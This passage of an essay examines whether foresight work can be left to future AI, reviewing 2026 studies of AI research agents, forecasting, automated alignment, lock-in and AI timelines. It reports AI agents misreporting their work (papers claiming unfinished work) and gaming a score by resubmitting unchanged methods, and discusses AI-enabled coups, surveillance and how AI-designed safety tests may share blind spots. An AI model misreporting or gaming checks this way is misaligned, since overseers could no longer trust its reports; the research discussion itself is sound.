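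This is the most useful part of the reply for people who think that AI will soon outdo them. A philosopher who can't write a better treatise than an AI can still do something worthwhile by working out what people should ask it or what it ought to refuse to do. The book on digital beings is, on almost any reading, work that has to be done early. MacAskill and Moorhouse list digital minds among the subjects where opportunities close before superintelligence can help, and they note that almost nobody has tried to think through what legal protections should look like.

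### Handing unfinished research to AI

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, an online post from 2025, extends this reasoning to research that humans have no hope of finishing. Its main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is for a system to have goals and make decisions, which might need decades of human effort before it produced a usable alignment technique. The post argues that such work is worth starting even for a researcher who expects transformative AI in five years and is sure she will not finish, because future AI researchers could use a half-developed research programme as a prompt and carry it further. Without it, people would have to rely on the AI's own judgement about what to investigate.

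One commenter on the post raised the most serious objection, that the programme might be wrong. If agent foundations rests on a mistaken picture of how AI systems work, then handing it to a million AI researchers would quickly entrench the mistake, and those researchers might have done better with no guidance. The same commenter guessed that short timelines still cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of about ten, since time spent on it is taken from work on existing systems. Another doubted that anyone would run the programme, because the leaders of AI companies will decide what their machines work on. Others replied that outside researchers could use publicly available models, although that may not help much if the companies keep the best models and most of the computing power for themselves.

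These objections apply more to some kinds of early work than to others. A researcher can reduce the risk of misleading her successors by leaving them questions, the reasons earlier answers failed and a way to judge new answers, rather than a doctrine to complete. She can also safely leave them data that can only be collected over time. One commenter gave the example of ageing research, much of which involves following slow changes in people's bodies over decades. A superintelligence could analyse thirty years of blood samples in an afternoon, but only if somebody had started taking them thirty years earlier.

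### What AI researchers could do in 2026

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes close to directly testing the hand-off. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, provided unpublished ideas for following up 15 of their own papers, along with the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents were each given every idea with its conditions, the original paper, and the paper's code and data. They had internet access, plenty of computing power and no time limit. None of the 135 papers they wrote met all the conditions.

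Worse, 114 of the 135 failed an honesty check. In many of them, the paper did not match the code or the reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed.

The score of zero out of 135 makes the papers look worse than they were, though. A paper failed if it missed a single item on a long list, and 128 of the 135 failed partly because they lacked files or records that the instructions required. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 84 per cent of the items about the research itself and 98 per cent of those about honesty, but it was also the judge, which is a reason for some suspicion. Newer models did much better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied 65 per cent of the honesty items, and Claude Opus 5.5 90 per cent.

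Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent less guidance and used human judges. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

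The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected this. But the agents lacked judgement about what to do next. One planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers told them that their papers were weak, they added caveats instead of changing course, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers and had already answered the question in their own way. But a repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

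AI systems do far better when somebody has already decided what counts as success. At Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five agents to train ten bad behaviours out of small language models, such as flattering users or making false statements despite having learned the correct information. Each behaviour came with three to five tests. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count.

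The agents improved the models on all ten habits, and their best methods also worked on an unseen test and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the habits, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

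Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas make good starting points. They began 30 runs with a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This counts against the idea that AI needs human guidance, at least where progress is easy to measure. But every run began with a survey of published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single trial on flattery, the agents' score fell from 29 to 21 per cent of the possible improvement. The literature also narrowed what the agents tried. In the work on flattery, 98 per cent of their methods built on one earlier approach. That approach happened to work, but most of the agents would presumably have followed it even if it hadn't, which is what critics of the hand-off fear.

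Results from the autumn of 2026 fit the same pattern. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains, though they have tried this with only one technique so far. In a twelve-week experiment that ended in November, AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies on a shared server. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, humans set the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, two AI judges gave the agents an average of 9.0 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.0 for the humans, but rated the humans slightly higher on novelty and significance (*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество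 с собственным журналом*, 2026, in Russian). AI judges may favour AI writing, so the humans' small lead on novelty is perhaps better evidence than the agents' large lead on rigour.

None of this refutes deferral, which is a bet on later systems, and AI systems are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the same group described ideas they had developed in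 conversation with an AI assistant, and one researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

The evidence is more useful for judging the stage before superintelligence, when the early problems arrive. If AI at that stage resembles the systems of 2026, it will be very good at improving whatever people can measure but unreliable at deciding what is worth measuring. An official deciding which rights to give digital beings would get a long, well-referenced report from it, but might be unable to tell whether the report was any good.

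### Forecasting

Foresight work consists largely of forecasting, and AI has caught up with human forecasters sooner than expected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI but projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was level with superforecasters, the people with the best records, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, in which hundreds of entrants predict real events, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

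A tournament win is weaker evidence than it seems. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by someone who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. It describes thoroughness as AI's great advantage. An AI agent can do a week of human research in half an hour, and for one question it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

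The bigger limitation is the type of question. The Cup's questions were due to resolve by September, and a traditional forecasting question asks only whether something will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists four kinds of forecast on which AI has yet to prove itself:

- what happens if some condition holds, where an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse than on ordinary questions
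- what a policy would cause, as opposed to what tends to accompany it
- how AI itself will progress, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year
- what will happen decades from now, since nobody wants to wait fifty years for the result of an experiment

In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

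A question such as "If parliament lets AI systems own property, will people be better off in 2060?" belongs to all four kinds at once. So the skill AI has demonstrated is not yet the one that would make foresight work redundant. Human experts have not demonstrated that skill either, so we can't assume a scholar's guess about 2060 is better than an AI system's just because the AI's is untested. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to measure causal forecasting with a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

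### Whether alignment itself can wait

The case for deferral makes an exception for alignment, but a leading proposal among alignment researchers is to hand that work to AI systems too. Humans would make sure that one generation of AI agents is safe, those agents would help to align the next, and so on until superintelligence. Chen and colleagues tested a small version of this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Only about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after full training. But the audit covered ten known failures, and Chen and colleagues warn that agents can do nothing about a failure that nobody has learned to measure.

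In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan could go wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Nobody can safely test a superintelligence by giving it a chance to cause a catastrophe, so researchers have to interpret indirect signs, such as how honestly it answers questions. Humans are bad at such judgements, and training AI to win human approval would leave behind the errors that humans are least likely to notice. In most sciences someone eventually finds the mistake, but in alignment that might happen only after the system has been released.

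Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If the same AI designed all three and gave them the same blind spot, all three will miss it one time in ten, and anyone who assumed independence would underestimate that risk a hundredfold. People therefore have to work out how to judge AI-generated research before they rely on it, and they cannot simply ask the AI whether to trust it.

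### If nobody can align superintelligence

The Forethought paper can also be criticized from the opposite direction, because its whole reply to deferral concerns what people should do besides alignment so that an aligned superintelligence leads to a good future. If alignment is out of reach, humans will have no say over what happens to the stars, and plans to distribute them fairly will be useless.

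The value of preparation depends on how likely alignment is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparation would raise the value of an aligned future from 60 to 65 per cent of the best it could be, and that a misaligned future is worth nothing. Preparation then adds 4.5 points on average if the chance of alignment is 90 per cent, and half a point if it is 10 per cent. If the same effort instead raised the chance of alignment by one percentage point, it would add 0.6 points in either case. Preparation is therefore a much better use of effort when the chance is 90 per cent, and alignment work is slightly better when it is 10 per cent. Preparation is worthless only if alignment is certain to fail, and in that case there is no reason to work on alignment either.

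Much of the preparation would also help if alignment proved very difficult. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend slowing the intelligence explosion, requiring tests before release, putting responsible people in charge and warning decision-makers early, all of which would give alignment researchers more time or make a reckless launch less likely. Human coups and engineered plagues could come before superintelligence whether or not anyone can align it. If nobody can, governments would have to decide whether to stop companies from building it, and no later AI system could settle that in time. One commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, who thinks safety research almost certainly cannot keep pace with AI's abilities, concludes that governance is necessary to prevent disaster and easier to achieve than technical alignment. If that is right, people should be working now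 on the treaties and institutions that deferral would leave until last.

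## Would an intelligence explosion make decisions irreversible?

The deadline argument depends on the claim that after an intelligence explosion, people, or AI systems working for them, will often be unable to correct mistakes. For example, if a book comes out too late to stop a bad law on digital beings, the law's effects may last only a few years if parliament can repeal it, but will last as long as civilisation does if nobody ever can.

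Repealing a law does not undo the harm it did. If companies run millions of suffering digital beings for three years before the law is repealed, those beings will still have suffered. But that is a reason to act quickly against any serious wrong, whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming.

### Degrees of permanence

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as a change from real uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. The paper avoids defining it as a state that nobody can change, because that requires specifying who cannot change what. A dictator who never dies, for example, would be able to abandon his ideology but wouldn't do so. MacAskill adopts the paper's definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and points out that it draws no sharp line between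 lock-in and milder ways in which early events shape later ones.

Claims on distant star systems may be truly irreversible. If a settled system is much easier to defend than to attack, the first settlers can keep it indefinitely, and even a brilliant critique of how people divided the stars would change nothing. Human extinction is the more familiar example, though MacAskill thinks it is less final than it looks. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if most other mammals survived.

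A constitution is usually hard, but not impossible, to change. The US Constitution has been amended 27 times, each time with the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. An author who misses the drafting can still campaign for an amendment, but she needs far more support than she would have needed at the start.

An early choice of technical standard often influences which one everyone ends up using, although anyone is free to choose differently. The model specifications that AI companies write for their systems are a current example. In a paper listed in Forethought's *Our research*, James Tillman argues that rules meant for today's chatbots could govern far more capable systems by default, through training data, company processes, users' habits and the public's expectations. A company could rewrite its specification next week, so this is only path-dependence.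 Late advice would still be useful, but it would meet more resistance each year.

A decision can become harder to reverse over time. For example, if AI systems enforced the American constitution and refused to recognise amendments, winning enough votes would no longer be sufficient to change it.

### How advanced AI could make things last

Rulers have often tried and failed to build regimes that would last forever. Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues ask what brought such regimes down, and whether it would still do so in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They don't assume superintelligence, so if they are right, lock-in could become possible well before AI can do the best work on how to avoid it.

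AGI could let an institution copy its founders' goals without error. Founders usually leave a text, and later generations argue over what it means. With AGI, they could leave a digital copy of a founder's brain, or an AI system that had spent years questioning them about difficult cases. When a new problem came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of either and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

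Computers can protect such a mind from decay by storing several copies of its data. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, independently of the others. If the machine keeps three copies and uses the version that most of them agree on, the chance of an error falls to about 1 in 3,400, and with five copies it falls to about 1 in 100,000. A meteorite could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep some on other continents and eventually on other planets.

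Even with perfect storage, an AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part of their argument, but they suggest that an institution could limit such changes by resetting its systems often, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and putting the same question to many copies in different ways. An institution that feared such changes enough could forbid any philosophy that might unsettle its values, which would permanently end foresight work.

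**Enforcement that needs no human help.** Tyrants need soldiers, police and clerks, and they often fall when these people stop obeying. In a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups that Forethought summarises, Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. The remaining threat to such a regime would be the population, which AI could also monitor.

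In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost roughly $10 an hour. At that price, one AI watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall, since computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade, and they expect AGI to make the world much richer. At the slow end, universal surveillance would still cost over $100 trillion a year after a decade. But a regime would probably not need to watch everyone all the time, because it would mainly have to stop people from building a rival army or escaping its reach.

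**Rulers who do not age.** Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks leaders' deaths were the main cause of ideological change in communist Russia and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that ending ageing alone would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Dictators mostly lose power for reasons other than old age.

Long life combined with copying would do much more. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime that could design its citizens would not need an immortal ruler. Moral views seem to change partly because children disagree with their parents, and a society that can choose the preferences of every new mind could lose that source of change. Even without a dictator, well-meaning companies and parents could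 bring this about by giving each new mind the moral opinions of the day. The book on digital beings treats the prospect as especially bleak, because companies could design digital beings that are content to be property and would never ask a court to free them.

**A first mover's lasting advantage.** If AI capability doubles every year, a country that is six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. For this kind of reason, MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. That country or alliance could then remove the outside pressure that has often upset regimes. Japan, for example, had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853.

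Space might make such a lead permanent. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to all the galaxies beyond, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If whoever arrived first could claim ownership, the strongest powers at the time would own nearly everything, while an auction would favour the richest. But a lead closer to Earth may be much less decisive. In another paper listed by Forethought, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse give about an 85 per cent chance that growth in space would bring the first mover a big lead that others could still overcome, and only about a 5 per cent chance that it would bring a decisive advantage.

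A regime would not need all these technologies at once. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of keeping power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the means to make a regime permanent. But the process works only if each step is safer than the last. A regime with a 90 per cent chance of getting through each step would have only a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten.

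### Possible and likely

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly about what AGI would make feasible. Their central claim is that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They do not say that anyone will try. They write that perhaps almost nobody would set up an institution they could not change later, or perhaps most people would come to similar views about what is good after enough thought.

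MacAskill goes further in his essay, where he says he thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects. He is answering people who believe that, extinction aside, the effects of anything we do now will fade over time. His main reason is that people with power usually try to keep it. During an intelligence explosion, they would also have good excuses for doing so, since the surveillance that protects a government from rebels could protect everyone from engineered plagues. Longer lives would also give rulers a selfish interest in the distant future.

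He supports this with historical purges, some of which succeeded. Pope Innocent III's crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and their sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But the effects of another purge he cites did not last. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, and Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass within a few years. History is good evidence that rulers will try to entrench their beliefs, but the claim that they will be able to do so permanently depends on technology that nobody has yet built.

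MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He therefore thinks that roughly a third of the uncertainty about how well things go in the long run will be gone by 2100. That is a lot for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

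### Is this the most influential time in history?

If people are about to fix the long-run future, then we live at an extraordinary moment. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, took this to mean that no other time is as influential as ours, and judged it "quite unlikely to be true". He measured a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it.

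He was interested in lock-in because it affects whether to spend money now or save it for later. Money that earns 5 per cent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so someone who cares about the far future needs a strong reason to spend it now. People in the future may also know better what to do with it. If we have a 60 per cent chance of making the right decision and they have an 80 per cent chance, we should leave the decision to them, unless lock-in would prevent them from making it.

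MacAskill's best-known argument against the idea that we live at the hinge of history is about prior probability, the chance we should give a claim before looking at the evidence for it. Suppose people settle one in a thousand of the Milky Way's stars, and a trillion trillion people are still to come. If we treat ourselves as a random sample of them, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. He accepts that there are strong arguments that this century is unusual, but he did not find them strong enough to overcome such a low prior probability.

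Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill is addressing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that the trillion trillion people will exist. If there is instead a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, that possibility alone gives us a chance of about 1 in 77,000 of being among the million most influential, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

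This is a good reply for people who worry about extinction. It is less useful to people who worry about lock-in, because they usually expect a vast population to live with the results. They can reply instead that anyone who believes in a trillion trillion future people already has to accept that we are astonishingly early, whatever they think about the hinge, since only about a hundred billion people have lived so far. Early people make choices that later people inherit, so once we accept that we are among the earliest, it is much less surprising that we should have unusual influence.

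MacAskill also argued that people have become better placed to improve the long-run future, so our successors will probably be better placed than we are. His example is an educated European in 1600, who knew too little science and had moral beliefs too badly mistaken to do much for the long-run future. Mogensen replies that MacAskill mostly compares the present with various earlier times and says little to show that influence was rising among those earlier times, so the present could be a single unusually influential period rather than part of a trend. Mogensen also finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear. On MacAskill's definition, time spent persuading more people to be impartial altruists counts as investment, but getting people to abolish judicial torture apparently counts as spending. A book that argues for the rights of digital beings could count as both.

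Lock-in would break the trend in any case. Our successors could be wiser than us in every way and still have little influence, because the important choices would no longer be open to them.

MacAskill's emphasis has since shifted a long way. In the hinge chapter he concluded that altruists should generally invest, and in the 2025 essay he says we have an obligation to try to steer civilisation while its course is still unsettled. The two positions are logically compatible, because even if a third of the uncertainty is settled this century, more could be settled in a later century, making that century more influential than ours. The deadline argument does not depend on the hinge claim either, only on there being some important choices that people can influence now and could not reopen later.

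### Why the danger has to end

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) gives another reason to be sceptical about the importance of the present. It shows that a high risk of extinction can make reducing that risk less valuable, whereas many people argue that high risk makes reducing it enormously valuable.

Suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, for ever, and each century it survives is equally good. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, adds two percentage points to our chance of surviving the century. But because survivors face the same risk in every later century, they can expect only five centuries altogether, including this one. The expected gain is therefore 2 per cent of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk were only 2 per cent, cutting it by a tenth would add a fifth of a percentage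 point, survivors could expect fifty centuries, and the gain would again be a tenth of a century. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival more, but survivors can expect a proportionally shorter future, so the two effects cancel exactly.

Reducing risk today is hugely valuable only if the danger is temporary. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, measured in centuries of human life.

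| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, illustrates this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. She should do almost anything to survive if the danger lasts only a weekend and a long, happy life follows. But if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does on the first day, so she might as well enjoy herself.

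Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly, because new technology created most of it and more is coming. People who hope that humanity will grow wiser have not explained how wisdom would cut the risk a hundredfold or more. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but he cites Ord's estimate that the existential risk from natural disasters is only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, against 1 in 6 from all causes. He also finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could take over the Earth but be unable to deal with a few colonists on Mars.

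Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. Many believers in the deadline expect roughly this. If a good transition ends within this century and leaves a risk of 0.1 per cent a century, his formula makes the same small cut in risk worth 20 centuries. If advanced AI just adds one more danger to a growing list, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century. So the deadline argument needs lock-in both to make failure permanent and to make success last long enough to be worth so much.

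The arrangements that would make the world safest would also make its mistakes hardest to correct. A world government with loyal AI police might keep extinction risk very low for a million years, but it might also enforce a cruel law about digital beings for that long. As a compromise, Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. It is unclear whether anyone could build one, but it seems a better aim for early work than locking in today's best answers.

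Thorstad's argument does not undermine ordinary reasons for urgency. Reducing the chance that everyone dies by two percentage points would save, on average, about 160 million of the eight billion people now alive. He accepts that the benefits to living people could justify some efforts to reduce this risk. But if the danger never ends, his argument does undermine the claim that the coming transition matters incomparably more than anything else scholars could work on.

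### If lock-in is only partial

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a well-timed book would prevent a law that does one unit of harm a year. The law would last 20 years if people could correct it, and 10,000 years if it were locked in. If lock-in is certain, the book prevents 10,000 units of harm. With a one-in-three chance of lock-in it prevents about 3,350 on average, and with a 1 per cent chance about 120. The value of the early work falls roughly in proportion to the chance of lock-in, to a minimum of 20 units when there is no chance of it.

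The calculation assumes that the book's influence lasts until lock-in. If parliament passes a good law in 2035, reverses it in 2050, and AI systems start enforcing whatever laws exist in 2060, the author's work has secured the good law for only 15 years. The formula therefore overvalues early work on a decision that other people will keep reopening and undervalues work on the last decision before lock-in, though usually nobody will know at the time which decision is the last.

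The kind of partial lock-in also matters. If uncertainty about the future falls by a third, that could mean a one-in-three chance that almost everything is settled this century, or it could mean that a third of the important questions will certainly be settled and the rest will stay open. In the first case, work on any of these questions loses about the same share of its value. In the second, an author should try to find out whether her question is one that will be settled. The legal status of digital beings may well be one, if companies design beings that never object to their status.

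## How much time is left, and what would end it?

An author who expects an intelligence explosion to settle her question still has to guess when the explosion will come. In November 2026, the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* said that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. A few months earlier, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel had expected artificial general intelligence in 2050. The forecasts differ partly because the two groups were predicting different events and partly because they disagree about how AI research works.

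### Four events that could end the useful period

People who warn that time is running out can have very different events in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists half a dozen, from AI taking over AI research to the death of everyone on Earth. Four events matter for writing the book on digital beings.

The earliest of these events is probably the full automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses the term Superhuman AI Researcher for AI so good that a company would rather have it than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is as likely as anything to start an intelligence explosion. Automating AI research would not by itself make her book useless, because the legislators would still be the same people, and a system superb at training AI models might still be poor at legal philosophy.

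Her book becomes redundant when AI does foresight work better than people do. Forecasters rarely ask directly when that will happen. The closest milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the AI Futures Project's term for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. AI could overtake her at foresight long before it overtakes experts in fields such as tax law and chip design, so this milestone is best read as the latest date by which her book would become redundant.

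Decision-makers could also become too overwhelmed to use her book or anyone else's. Mowshowitz's nearest equivalent is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point is hard to define. When Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of power. Ord's threshold for transformative AI, a doubling of the rate of technological progress, is a usable substitute. Such a doubling would strain any parliament, and Ord chose it because it is likely to disrupt plans that come to fruition afterwards.

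Superintelligence probably comes last, and it makes permanent lock-in easiest to imagine, although Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would be enough.

### The forecasts

In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years. He therefore sees about a 10 per cent chance that it arrives before 2029 and the same chance that it arrives after 2126. In July he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that his median was still 2038, but that he could not rule out transformative AI arriving in the next nine months.

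Ord also describes the timeline of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and is known for expecting advanced AI early. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28 per cent chance that it would happen during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after that, and 24 per cent later still. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary, and that it fits his own timeline too.

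By November Kokotajlo sounded much more definite. He and his co-authors all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

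Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, went further that month, giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continued at its current pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (in Japanese). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a consensus among people who worry about AI risk that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

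Other forecasters have later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median date was 2050, assuming this happens before 2100. On Metaculus, the median in late July was 2028 for "weakly general AI" and 2032 for the "first general AI system".

| Forecaster | When, in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
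|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027, if nobody slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody slows down |
| Christiano | November | Superintelligence | about 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | by March | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
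| Metaculus | July | First general AI system | median 2032 |
| Ord | March | Transformative AI | median 2038; 80% interval from about 2029 to 2126 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May | AGI | median 2050, if before 2100 |

These dates depend on conditions that are easy to miss. The Institute's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so its view amounts very roughly to a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. In August the AI Futures Project's forecasters decided to predict only what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance to an event in 2027 on that assumption, but thinks there is a one-in-four chance that companies or governments slow down enough to prevent it. Her overall forecast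 should then be 45 per cent.

People who seem to disagree may also be describing different parts of the same timeline. Ord, for example, believes both that AI could transform the world within a few years and that it will more likely take ten or twenty.

Much of the disagreement is about evidence. Ord argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates, because that would mean assuming almost all of their peers are wrong. He notes that the experts' own ranges are wide too. In a 2023 comparison of leading estimates, every 80 per cent interval was at least 50 years long. The AI Futures Project relies instead on trends it can measure, and revises its forecasts when those trends change. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace people in 99 per cent of remote jobs was 2027, and he then moved it later. In April 2026,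 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. An author who planned around his medians would have had to replan every few months.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The November forecasts are based largely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing researchers and studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

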